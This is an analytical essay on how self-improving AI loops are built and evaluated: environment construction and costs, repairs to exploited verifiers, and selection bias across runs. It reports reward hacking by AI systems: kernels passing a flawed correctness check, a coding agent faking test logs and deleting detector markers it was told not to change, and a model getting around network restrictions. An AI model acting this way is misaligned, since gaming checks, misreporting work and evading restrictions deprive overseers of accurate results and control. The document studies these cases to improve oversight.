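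At eight minutes each, 128 projects take about 17 of the 20 hours of human labour that Yang and colleagues report for the whole collection of 50,137 tasks. The 20 hours work out at about a second and a half per task, but they leave out the years that developers spent on the code and tests, and can hardly include the time the researchers spent devising ways to plant bugs.

### What an office environment adds

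An office agent must also work with colleagues and with applications that save the results of its actions. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six imitation applications, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, that people built with the help of a coding agent. The builders control the screens, the database and its contents, so they can score a task by inspecting the database. If the task is to move a meeting, for example, the scoring program can look up the meeting's new time.

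The simulated office in *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) starts with about 112 files and five or six simulated colleagues. The agent exchanges about 31 messages with them over a simulated month, which takes 8.6 hours to run. Resetting environments matters more as training grows. *Agent World Model* (2026) runs 1,024 copies of its environments at every training step, and each has to restart cleanly.

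Experts often write the tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of agents in banking, law and consulting, they wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces with about 166 files each. They tried their drafts on leading models and then made the tasks harder. Each task has about four scoring criteria and went through several rounds of review.

The choice of files given to an agent can by itself affect its test score. *WorkWorlds* (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real company, and asked experts to select the files for each task, as designers of such tests usually do. Agents met 76.7 percent of the criteria with the experts' selections and 68.0 percent with everything the employee could see. An expert who chooses the relevant files has already done part of the agent's job. Switching from one expert's selection to another's for the same task changed the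 result by 6.6 points on average. These are test scores, so they don't show how much the same choices would matter in training.

### Who builds environments and what they cost

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter. Laboratories have their own teams and also buy from specialist start-ups and from older data firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. Software companies probably help build environments around their own products. Open collections also exist, such as Prime Intellect's, and Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 start-ups that sell environments. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one of them, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million.

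The price of a website copy below comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a seller | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

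SemiAnalysis reports that environment companies hire overseas developers to copy websites, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, they would have cost between $4 million and $20 million.

Total spending is much harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. But Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with sellers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would probably leave that spending well short of $1 billion, though the estimate excludes Anthropic's own staff. Both figures are much smaller than the $19 billion that, according to Barber and Denain, OpenAI was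 projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

The number of workers is also uncertain. Mercor hires professionals such as lawyers and doctors to help train models. In October 2025, it had over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*, a summary of the chief executive's remarks. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, so many of them must work only occasionally.

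Mercor has since grown, with gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of AI models, according to financial documents cited by The Information. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same report. At that share, contractors received roughly $2.3 million a day.

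Mercor's chief executive claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network. If even a tenth of them were working, they would earn less than $5 a day on average, so the figure can't be a count of active workers. Mercor's contractors also grade answers and do other work, and only part of the money pays for environments. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

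Much of the work is supervision. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Someone has to make sure that contractors aren't having a language model write the tasks, that each task is possible, and that a model can't get a high score by cheating. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. If it never succeeds, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer to show that it is possible.

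### Why papers rarely mention the builders

Laboratories disclose little about their training environments, in part for commercial reasons. A laboratory that pays four or five times as much for exclusive use has little reason to describe what it bought. Barber and Denain also report that laboratories build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Sellers can't provide the missing details, because they often don't know how a customer uses their environments.

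Papers also tend to treat environments as equipment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the number of agent tasks of each type, whether the environment was "real" or "synthesized", and whether the prompts were "extracted" or "synthesized". The labels for its 24,667 coding tasks, "real" and "extracted", indicate where the material came from but omit the software developers who wrote the code, reported the faults and fixed them.

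An environment determines what a model practises and what it gets rewarded for, although the case for treating the starting model's text as background applies to environments too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose later training used no new algorithms, and credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". If that is right, an account that omits the environments misses most of the explanation. The paper says that employees and outside partners supplied records of their work, but its description of the process doesn't say how many contributed or how many hours they spent.

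### Environments that models build

Models now do much of the construction. For DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent built 1,827 environments for general tasks such as planning a trip:

1. The agent received a category of task, a workspace and a search tool. It gathered data from the web and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and a program to check the solution. The solving program could use the tools but couldn't read the database directly. The agent revised the two programs until the solution passed.
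4. It made the task harder, updated both programs and added tools if necessary.
5. DeepSeek trained a model on the results and kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

One finished task is hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check. The task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel.

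The agent wrote the tasks, tools and checkers. DeepSeek's researchers designed the procedure, banned the shortcut through the database and set the filter. Other people had written the web pages. These fully generated environments supplied 4,417 of the 85,267 agent tasks (about 5 percent). For the coding tasks, an agent only installed the software. DeepSeek kept an environment if the developers' own fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing tests.

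SWE-smith's experiments give some idea of which human contributions a model can replace. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on repairs of different kinds of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 9.2 percent when the bugs came from undoing developers' real fixes, 8.8 percent when they arose as a model rewrote a function from its description, and 8.6 percent when they came from mechanical edits. These differences are within the margin of error. The score was lower, at 5.7 percent, when a model was asked to insert bugs on purpose. Bug reports written by a model led to a score of 7.7 percent, about the same as the 7.8 percent from the original reports.

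Generated bugs and reports can apparently replace human-written ones. But every version kept the developers' code and tests, and the tests filtered out half of the candidate bugs because those bugs caused no test to fail.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) takes a less favourable view of generated tasks. It reports that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real faults, and concludes that real-world data is "inherently more effective". A slight difference is weak evidence for that, and when Yang and colleagues trained on 500 examples from each collection, SWE-smith gave a score about 8 points higher. Real and generated data are also not fully separate. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the system that *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* proposes uses agents to build the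 environments and write the tests and problem statements.

By September 2026, DeepSeek had automated more of the process. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one agent decides whether a software project is suitable, picks a starting point, and designs the task and its scoring criteria. Another sets up the environment, writes the tests and task description, and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, so building environments has itself become a self-improvement loop.

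People still supply the raw material for these environments. DeepSeek starts from popular public projects and from coding sessions that employees and partners recorded, favouring sessions that were complex or where the model did badly. For office tasks, it copies the interfaces of software that appears in their records and recreates situations where employees reported that the model had failed.

Other systems that use different starting material include *Micius-Flash* (2026) for semiconductor engineering, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) and *Agent-World* (2026) for more general agents, and *AutoBuddy* (2026) for testing office assistants.

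| System | What people supplied | What models generated | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Micius-Flash* | Real work scenarios that experts had reviewed | Interactive environments and tasks with several steps | Verification of agents' attempts |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Public software interfaces, code changes, fault reports and documents | Tasks and reference answers | Agents look for leaked answers and inconsistencies, then repair or reject |
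| *Agent-World* | Themes from three real-world sources, and web data | Databases and tools | Tests that the agent writes along with the tools |
| *AutoBuddy* | A description of a company, its size and its systems, and business tools from an earlier benchmark | A detailed company profile and documents | A program checks that every request contains what its answer depends on |

*AutoGym* (2026) starts with a blueprint of the context, the acceptable solutions and the checks, then builds the environment from it. It criticises earlier systems for generating a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution.

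### Whether the harness is the main human contribution

In a March 2026 dissertation, Zitong Yang argues that as AI systems get better at generating and testing ideas, "the harness becomes the primary locus of human contribution". Yang uses "harness" broadly to include the environment and the scoring as well as the code around a model.

The argument draws on experiments in which models searched for better training methods. In one, they tried to shorten the time a small language model needs to reach a set level of accuracy at predicting text. Yang found that the most important design decisions were about how to set up such experiments, not about individual ideas. Researchers can use test results to see which variation scores higher, but not to decide what is worth measuring, which constraints to respect or what counts as progress. Those choices reflect human goals, so Yang expects researchers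 to move from searching for improvements themselves to choosing what the search should aim for.

Generated environments are a good test of Yang's argument, which is about intent, because models build most of the harness in them. DeepSeek's agents even decide how to score individual tasks. People still supply the intent, though their share would be shrinking quickly if they contributed mainly by building. DeepSeek chose to train on the situations in which its employees had found the model inadequate, and it could not have learned from any test result that those employees' work was what mattered.

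However, much of this intent comes from people who never designed a harness. An employee who reports that a model ruined a spreadsheet wants a better spreadsheet, and a developer who writes a test wants to protect a project. DeepSeek's system turns the report and the test into training objectives. The employee and the developer contribute more like the people whose writing trained the starting model than like a researcher choosing a goal.

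Besides intent, a harness contains knowledge of where to look. The experts in *WorkWorlds* received the same tasks, but they contributed this knowledge through their choices of files, which changed the scores by several points.

The word "primary" is the hardest part of Yang's claim to defend. The argument shows that a loop can't get its goals from test results alone, but something can be indispensable without accounting for most of an improvement. DeepSeek's "essentially all" doesn't settle the question, because it counts employees' records and generated tasks together. One way to separate them would be to run the same construction process twice, once from employees' sessions and failure reports and once from topics a model proposed, then train the same starting model on each resulting set. Comparing the two trained models on held-out real work would show how much people's choice of material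 had added.

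## Repairs made while a loop is running

Designers rarely get a verifier or an environment right the first time. When a loop starts reward hacking, someone has to fix the flaw it exploits. Lenat did a version of this when he deleted bad heuristics between Eurisko's overnight runs. The 305 environment fixes in *Avalon-M1* show how routine such repairs have become.

### The repair cycle

Most repairs follow the same steps:

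1. A score rises faster than anyone expected, or higher than seems possible.
2. A person, or a model acting as a monitor, reads the outputs behind it.
3. Someone works out how those outputs scored well without doing the task.
4. The designer or operator changes the verifier or the environment.
5. The operator resumes the run, restarts it from an earlier point, or keeps the old outputs and rescores them.

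Rescoring takes the least work of the three options in step 5, but it can't recover the effort that the loop spent on the exploit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes agents that had 40 attempts to speed up each of 59 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). Once an agent found a shortcut, it tended to reuse it in later attempts. Filtering out the bad attempts afterwards cut one agent's average speedup from 5.34 times to 2.85 times. That agent might have achieved more than 2.85 if someone had blocked the shortcuts as they appeared.

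Resuming has a different drawback when the loop trains a model's weights. The repair stops further rewards for the exploit, but the model keeps whatever it learned from the earlier rewards.

Each repair also gives the loop more information about the task. The kernels came from KernelBench, a standard set of 250 problems. Each problem supplies code written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the task is to write a faster kernel with the same output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists submissions that just called existing library functions, and others that included a new kernel but never used it. To rule these out, someone has to specify that the kernel must be new and must perform the computation. People already knew these requirements, but the original checks didn't enforce them.

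Some of the added rules are debatable. The 2026 experiments rejected working solutions made up entirely of library calls because the aim was to test kernel writing, but someone who only wanted fast code would have counted them. Counting them would have raised the average speedup of one agent, based on the small model GPT-5-mini, from 1.27 to 2.28 times.

If a report covers only the final run, readers can't tell that some of the verifier's rules were added after researchers saw the model cheat. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, is more explicit about such repairs. The researchers analysed how the model failed and wrote strict rule-based checks in response.

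Repairs are also easy to undervalue because they usually lower the score, so crediting each input with the points it added would give most repairs negative credit. Without repairs, though, much of the later rise in score would come from the system getting better at cheating.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate PyTorch code into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. It then repeatedly altered the kernels and kept fast ones that passed a correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

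Users of the social network X tested the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and pointed out that Sakana's own benchmark runs had given inconsistent results, so the company had a warning sign before it published.

Sakana thanked a user called main_horse for the discovery, in a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana said it had fixed the evaluation code and would revise its paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI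 CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means 1.1 to 2 times as fast, instead of 10 to 100 times.

The fuller repair did not come until September, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded problems with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs, so the researchers built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways.

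The 2026 kernel experiments included a review of the original system's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, a language model examined the fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if it found cheating or only library calls. It examined 450 kernels to find an acceptable one for 52 of 57 problems. The accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. This figure can't be compared directly with 1.49, because the problems, the system and the type of average all differ. The review also relied on Sakana's timings and appeared in a paper that presents a competing method. Even so, both figures suggest that the system produced a real but modest improvement, and that flaws in the evaluation accounted for most of the original claim.

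People who had neither designed nor operated the system found the first flaw. They could find it only because Sakana had published its kernels, and their work would not appear in any list of the project's staff or costs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The CUDA Engineer's loop exploited a verifier that people believed was sound. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness but not the model inside it. It tests each new version on programming tasks and archives those that can still edit code. Later versions branch from this archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 percent over 80 rounds.

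They also noticed that when its input grew very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these fake logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later assumed its changes had been tested.

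Zhang and colleagues then used the loop to try to fix this. They had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If those markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point on a task for avoiding such imitation, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

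Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which is consistent with full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting claimed tool results from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for in the log, although it had been instructed not to change them.

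Both lines of agents changed the text that the detector would check. Zhang and colleagues knew what the score was meant to measure, so they accepted deleting fake results as a partial solution, since it keeps the agent from treating them as real later. They rejected deleting the markers because that only hides the problem. The agent that deleted the markers scored higher, however, so a loop that simply reported its highest scorer would have reported a complete success.

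Sakana AI says the cheating was easy to detect because the archive records every change to the code. Zhang and colleagues chose to keep that record and to hide the detector's code from the agents. They found that agents cheated more often when they could see the detector's code, so the researchers had apparently tried that first. They don't give the rates or say how many runs came before the one they describe.

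### What companies disclose about their own repairs

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and risks. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated how concerning each one was. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

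The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made a task easier. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The review flagged about 0.2 percent of episodes for the broader behavior of gaining access that the task had not granted. These rates are low, but a million episodes would include about 100 successes. Each success probably earned a reward unless someone caught it. In the card's account of this review, Anthropic doesn't say which environments it repaired or whether it discarded the affected episodes.

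Anthropic also tests its models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of these tasks, or 20.0 percent when the prompt discouraged it. Anthropic reports that this was slightly lower than for any of its earlier models. Because Anthropic built the test separately from its training environments, patches to particular training tasks are unlikely to explain the drop alone. Repairs in general, other changes to training, or a more capable model could still explain it.

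The rate depends heavily on which episodes are counted. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports a figure from the card for the next model, Claude Fable 5, that covers only coding environments where the risk of cheating was high. In about 24 percent of those training episodes the model showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the blog describes 6 percent as "actively exploitative". The difference between that 6 percent and the 0.2 percent for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't show that cheating rose thirtyfold.

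In a later assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that reward bad behaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident. The company held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs longer while it set stricter requirements for their environments.

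The companies also correct their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, and six days after publication OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a test that existed earlier could have influenced the training. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The original card described an improved verifier for grading one benchmark, but Anthropic had produced the published scores before that verifier was in place.

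These disclosures give much more information about how often models cheat than about what people did in response. An outsider could not estimate from the figures above how much of a model's improvement depended on repairs.

### Automated defences and the people behind them

The simplest defence is an instruction not to cheat, but it doesn't work reliably. In the 2026 kernel experiments, adding this instruction to four versions of the GPT-5-mini agent raised the total number of attempts flagged for cheating from 97 to 126. The number fell in two versions and rose in the other two.

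Hidden tests are stronger because an agent can't tailor its work to checks it never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents optimised code against tests they could access, while researchers measured the results on tasks the agents couldn't see. A widening gap between the two scores is a sign of reward hacking that people can notice without reading the code. But someone has to choose hidden tasks that represent the real goal, and hiding the detector did not stop agent 114.

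Models can also review outputs. Lange and colleagues used three model reviewers to filter kernels before testing them on real hardware. The reviewers identified compilation errors with 82 percent accuracy, memory errors with 80 percent and numerical errors with 73 percent, where guessing would give 50. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, so the differences between them mean little. The researchers found it hard to write good instructions for the reviewers by hand, so they had another model write them, learning from correct and incorrect kernels that the researchers supplied.

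The kernel experiments of 2026 combined a model reviewer with a check based on physics. The researchers estimated the shortest time in which the chip could do each calculation, and rejected any kernel that seemed to beat this by more than 10 percent. An agent can't sway this check by argument, but most of the cheating kernels were too slow to trigger it. The model reviewer caught many of the rest, using distinctions the researchers drew. For instance, a kernel that skipped a required step counted as cheating, while one that worked only for the memory layout used in the test had a "minor issue" and stayed in the results.

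Automation lets a few people check several hundred thousand transcripts, far more than any team could read. It also moves much of the human work from reading outputs to deciding in advance what counts as cheating, which helps most with known kinds of exploit. In both the CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people found new exploits by examining code or rerunning it. Models have become much better at such work since those 2025 cases, but someone still has to check the monitors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) devotes a section to deliberate attempts to defeat its monitoring of training.

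### A repair log

Readers of a self-improvement claim should ask for a log with an entry for every repair, including repairs made in abandoned runs. Each entry should also identify the published scores that it affects, which would have prevented the mistake in Anthropic's card. The two cases in this section would look like this:

| Entry | CUDA Engineer | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025, with a new benchmark in September | Not given; the paper appeared in May 2025 |
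| Symptom | Speedups of 10 to 100 times that outsiders could not reproduce | A perfect score after two modifications |
| Who found it | Users of X | The researchers, from the record of code changes |
| Change | Stricter evaluation code, then varied inputs and several timing methods | No repair to the detector reported |
| Results discarded | The original claim, and later all problems with known flaws | Agent 114 as a solution |
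| Score before and after | 3.13 and 1.49 times, for the newer version | 2.0 and 1.67, the best score without cheating |

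## Choosing among runs, seeds and outputs

When a loop stops, people still have to decide what to publish. They may have several runs of the loop to choose from, as well as different random seeds, test problems, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and finished outputs.

Selection inside a loop is part of the method. When autoresearch keeps an edit because it lowered the score, anyone who runs the same code gets the same selection. But if the researchers ran the code 16 times and reported the best run, someone who runs it once will get a typical run instead. The full method was then to run the code 16 times and pick the best run, which takes 16 times as much compute.

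A gain from choosing among results can fairly be credited to the loop only if a program could apply the same rule every time. Lenat's morning culling took place inside Eurisko's loop, but it depended on his taste, so nobody else could repeat it. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of agents that train small language models, a program could choose the checkpoint with the best proxy score, a stand-in for the final tests. One agent's average result on five separate benchmarks was 1.4 to 3.2 points higher at that checkpoint than at the last one. That gain can fairly be credited to the loop, although the chosen checkpoints still did worse in mathematics than the untrained model.

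### Why the best of several results looks too good

Suppose 16 runs are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best run will on average score 1.77 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points, above the mean. If someone repeats that run with a new random seed, the advantage will on average disappear. The best of four runs would on average score about 2.1 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 5 points.

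Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the runs also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When real differences have standard deviation s and luck has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, half of the lead is luck.

A person who only chooses among outputs adds very little to the content of the result. Choosing one of N outputs adds at most log₂ N bits, because that many yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the choice. The limit is 4 bits for a choice among 16 and about 10 for a choice among 1,000. Someone who picks the best of 16 essays can't have supplied that essay's argument. The total limit grows with each further choice, and it doesn't apply to anyone who also rewrites the prompt or supplies data.

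The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure the choice's value or how much it distorts the published score. Four bits may be enough to pick the one correct proof out of 16. In the example of the 16 equal runs, 4 bits raise the loop's published score by 3.5 points without improving the loop.

### An experiment with 600 held-out items

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops that rewrite a model's instructions. In each round, a Qwen model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a small selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types, sort bank customers' messages by purpose, and solve school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items for each task.

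Their model divides the luck into two parts. All four candidates are compared with the same current instruction, so an error in that instruction's score shifts their measured gains by the same amount and can't affect which one wins. The rest of the luck is specific to each candidate, and this part makes the winner look better than it is.

This example uses values within the observed range. Real differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance variation in each candidate's score is 5.6 points on a 16-item selection set. The highest-scoring of four candidates will appear to lead their average by 7.7 points, of which only 3.4 are real. With 256 items, chance variation falls to 1.4 points and the apparent lead to 5.3 points, of which 5.0 are real.

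Luck is especially harmful when most proposals are bad. In exploratory runs, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, so some of the changes that scored well actually made the instruction worse.

The formula assumes new selection items in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang tested reused sets in a preregistered study, writing down the design and five hypotheses before the first of its 336 runs. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the selection score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-item loops, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

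Selecting with more items sometimes produced better instructions as well as more accurate scores. On the task of sorting questions, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics, more items had no clear benefit.

In the preregistered study, Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for adopting changes, and none reliably beat the simple rule of taking the highest scorer. The first required a statistically significant win over the current instruction. The second picked a winner on half of the selection items and confirmed it on the other half. The third used a pilot study to discount measured gains.

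With 16 items, held-out accuracy was 2.1 points lower under the pilot-based rule and 1.6 points lower under the confirmation rule, though both differences could be due to chance. In sorting questions, using the significance test led to a loss of 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The study had a good chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the pilot-based rule, but it could have missed a smaller one.

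Hu and Tang suggest that an instruction that scores well by luck may already be hard to replace, because later candidates must beat its inflated score. A stricter rule would make replacing it even harder. They did not isolate this effect.

The problem persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from a competent instruction. It also appeared in GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, when GEPA started from its own earlier best result. The table gives average gains in percentage points, first on the selection set and then on the held-out items.

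| Loop and task | 16 items: selection gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 items: selection gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, questions | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, bank messages | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, questions | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA reports results from separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine its claims. But they show why nobody should quote the score that such a program displays during selection.

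An audit that scores the first and current instructions on 64 fresh items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points.

All of these loops edited instructions, and none involved coding or long agent tasks. Agents' results usually vary more between attempts, which would make the winner's curse larger if the real differences between candidates stayed the same.

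Loops that improve an agent's harness may make many attempts at the test tasks, and so find answers to those tasks without producing a harness that helps on others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares them with simpler uses of the same budget, such as independent attempts. According to Hu and Tang's summary, the improved harnesses did not consistently outperform these alternatives.

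### How much a random seed can change a score

A random seed can affect a model's score during testing by changing the words the model chooses when it answers. It can also affect the score during training by changing things such as the order of the data, which produces a different model.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used in testing. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure probably describes the full range of scores, because independent answers to the 30 problems in one of the tests can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 16 runs would typically score almost 9 points above the model's average, which is fewer than three extra correct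 answers on a 30-problem test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least ten tests on sets this small. They also retested several small models that other groups had trained from the same DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. On the 30-problem test, the gains fell within the range of scores that the starting model got with different random seeds. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in Qwen2.5-Math models.

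Even a model that has not changed can seem to learn and forget. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model the same 200 problems twice, with settings chosen to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. The main cause was how the server batched requests. In a direct test, 16 verdicts changed when the researchers sent many requests at once, compared with 4 when they sent them one at a time.

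Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own most common answers, using several random seeds. With one seed, the model lost 0.55 problems for every problem it gained. With another, it lost 1.53. A researcher who ran only one of these seeds could have concluded that the method did more good than harm, or more harm than good, depending on the seed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new random seeds. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, which covers only variation from sampling. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but the standard deviation for one agent's programming result was 6.9.

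Scores on larger tests often vary much less. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three systems with five random seeds each. The standard deviation was at most 1 point on test sets with more than 3,000 questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125. *DERELAB* (2026) redrew its reasoning questions 20 times and found little variation for most of its eight models. A lucky random seed could therefore plausibly produce a 3-point gain on 30 questions, but is unlikely to produce a 20-point gain on thousands.

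### FunSearch found its record in 4 of 140 runs

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that resembles AlphaEvolve, used a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects. One of its targets was a large cap set, a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. It found a record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, someone repeating the work would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success.

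The record is valid despite the 136 other runs. A computer can verify the 512-point cap set exactly by checking every set of three points, so the result holds even if FunSearch found it by luck. A mathematician needs only one such set, so picking the best output is legitimate here. Because DeepMind counted every run, readers can also judge how reliable the method is and how much computing it takes.

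The count of successful runs also shows that not every FunSearch result was a rare stroke of luck. On a problem about packing items into bins, all ten runs beat the two standard methods.

This defence of selection depends on an exact check for the property that matters. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that when such a check is easy to run, the main difficulty is generating candidates. For most scientific ideas, people still have to judge whether a result is new and worth pursuing.

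### How people chose the AI Scientist's papers

The AI Scientist is a system from Sakana AI and academic partners that proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One got an average score of 6.33, above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) states that the team "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage".

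For the successful paper, people picked one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. That is one combination out of 4,800, or about 12 bits of information. Across all three submissions there were 161 ideas and 37 write-ups. In its first account of the experiment, the team reported only about 40 ideas.

Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater total cost. This is convincing as a claim about who wrote the text, because 12 bits are far too few to specify the text of a paper. People contributed more to one of the unsuccessful submissions, by steering the prompt towards practical subjects and choosing suitable datasets.

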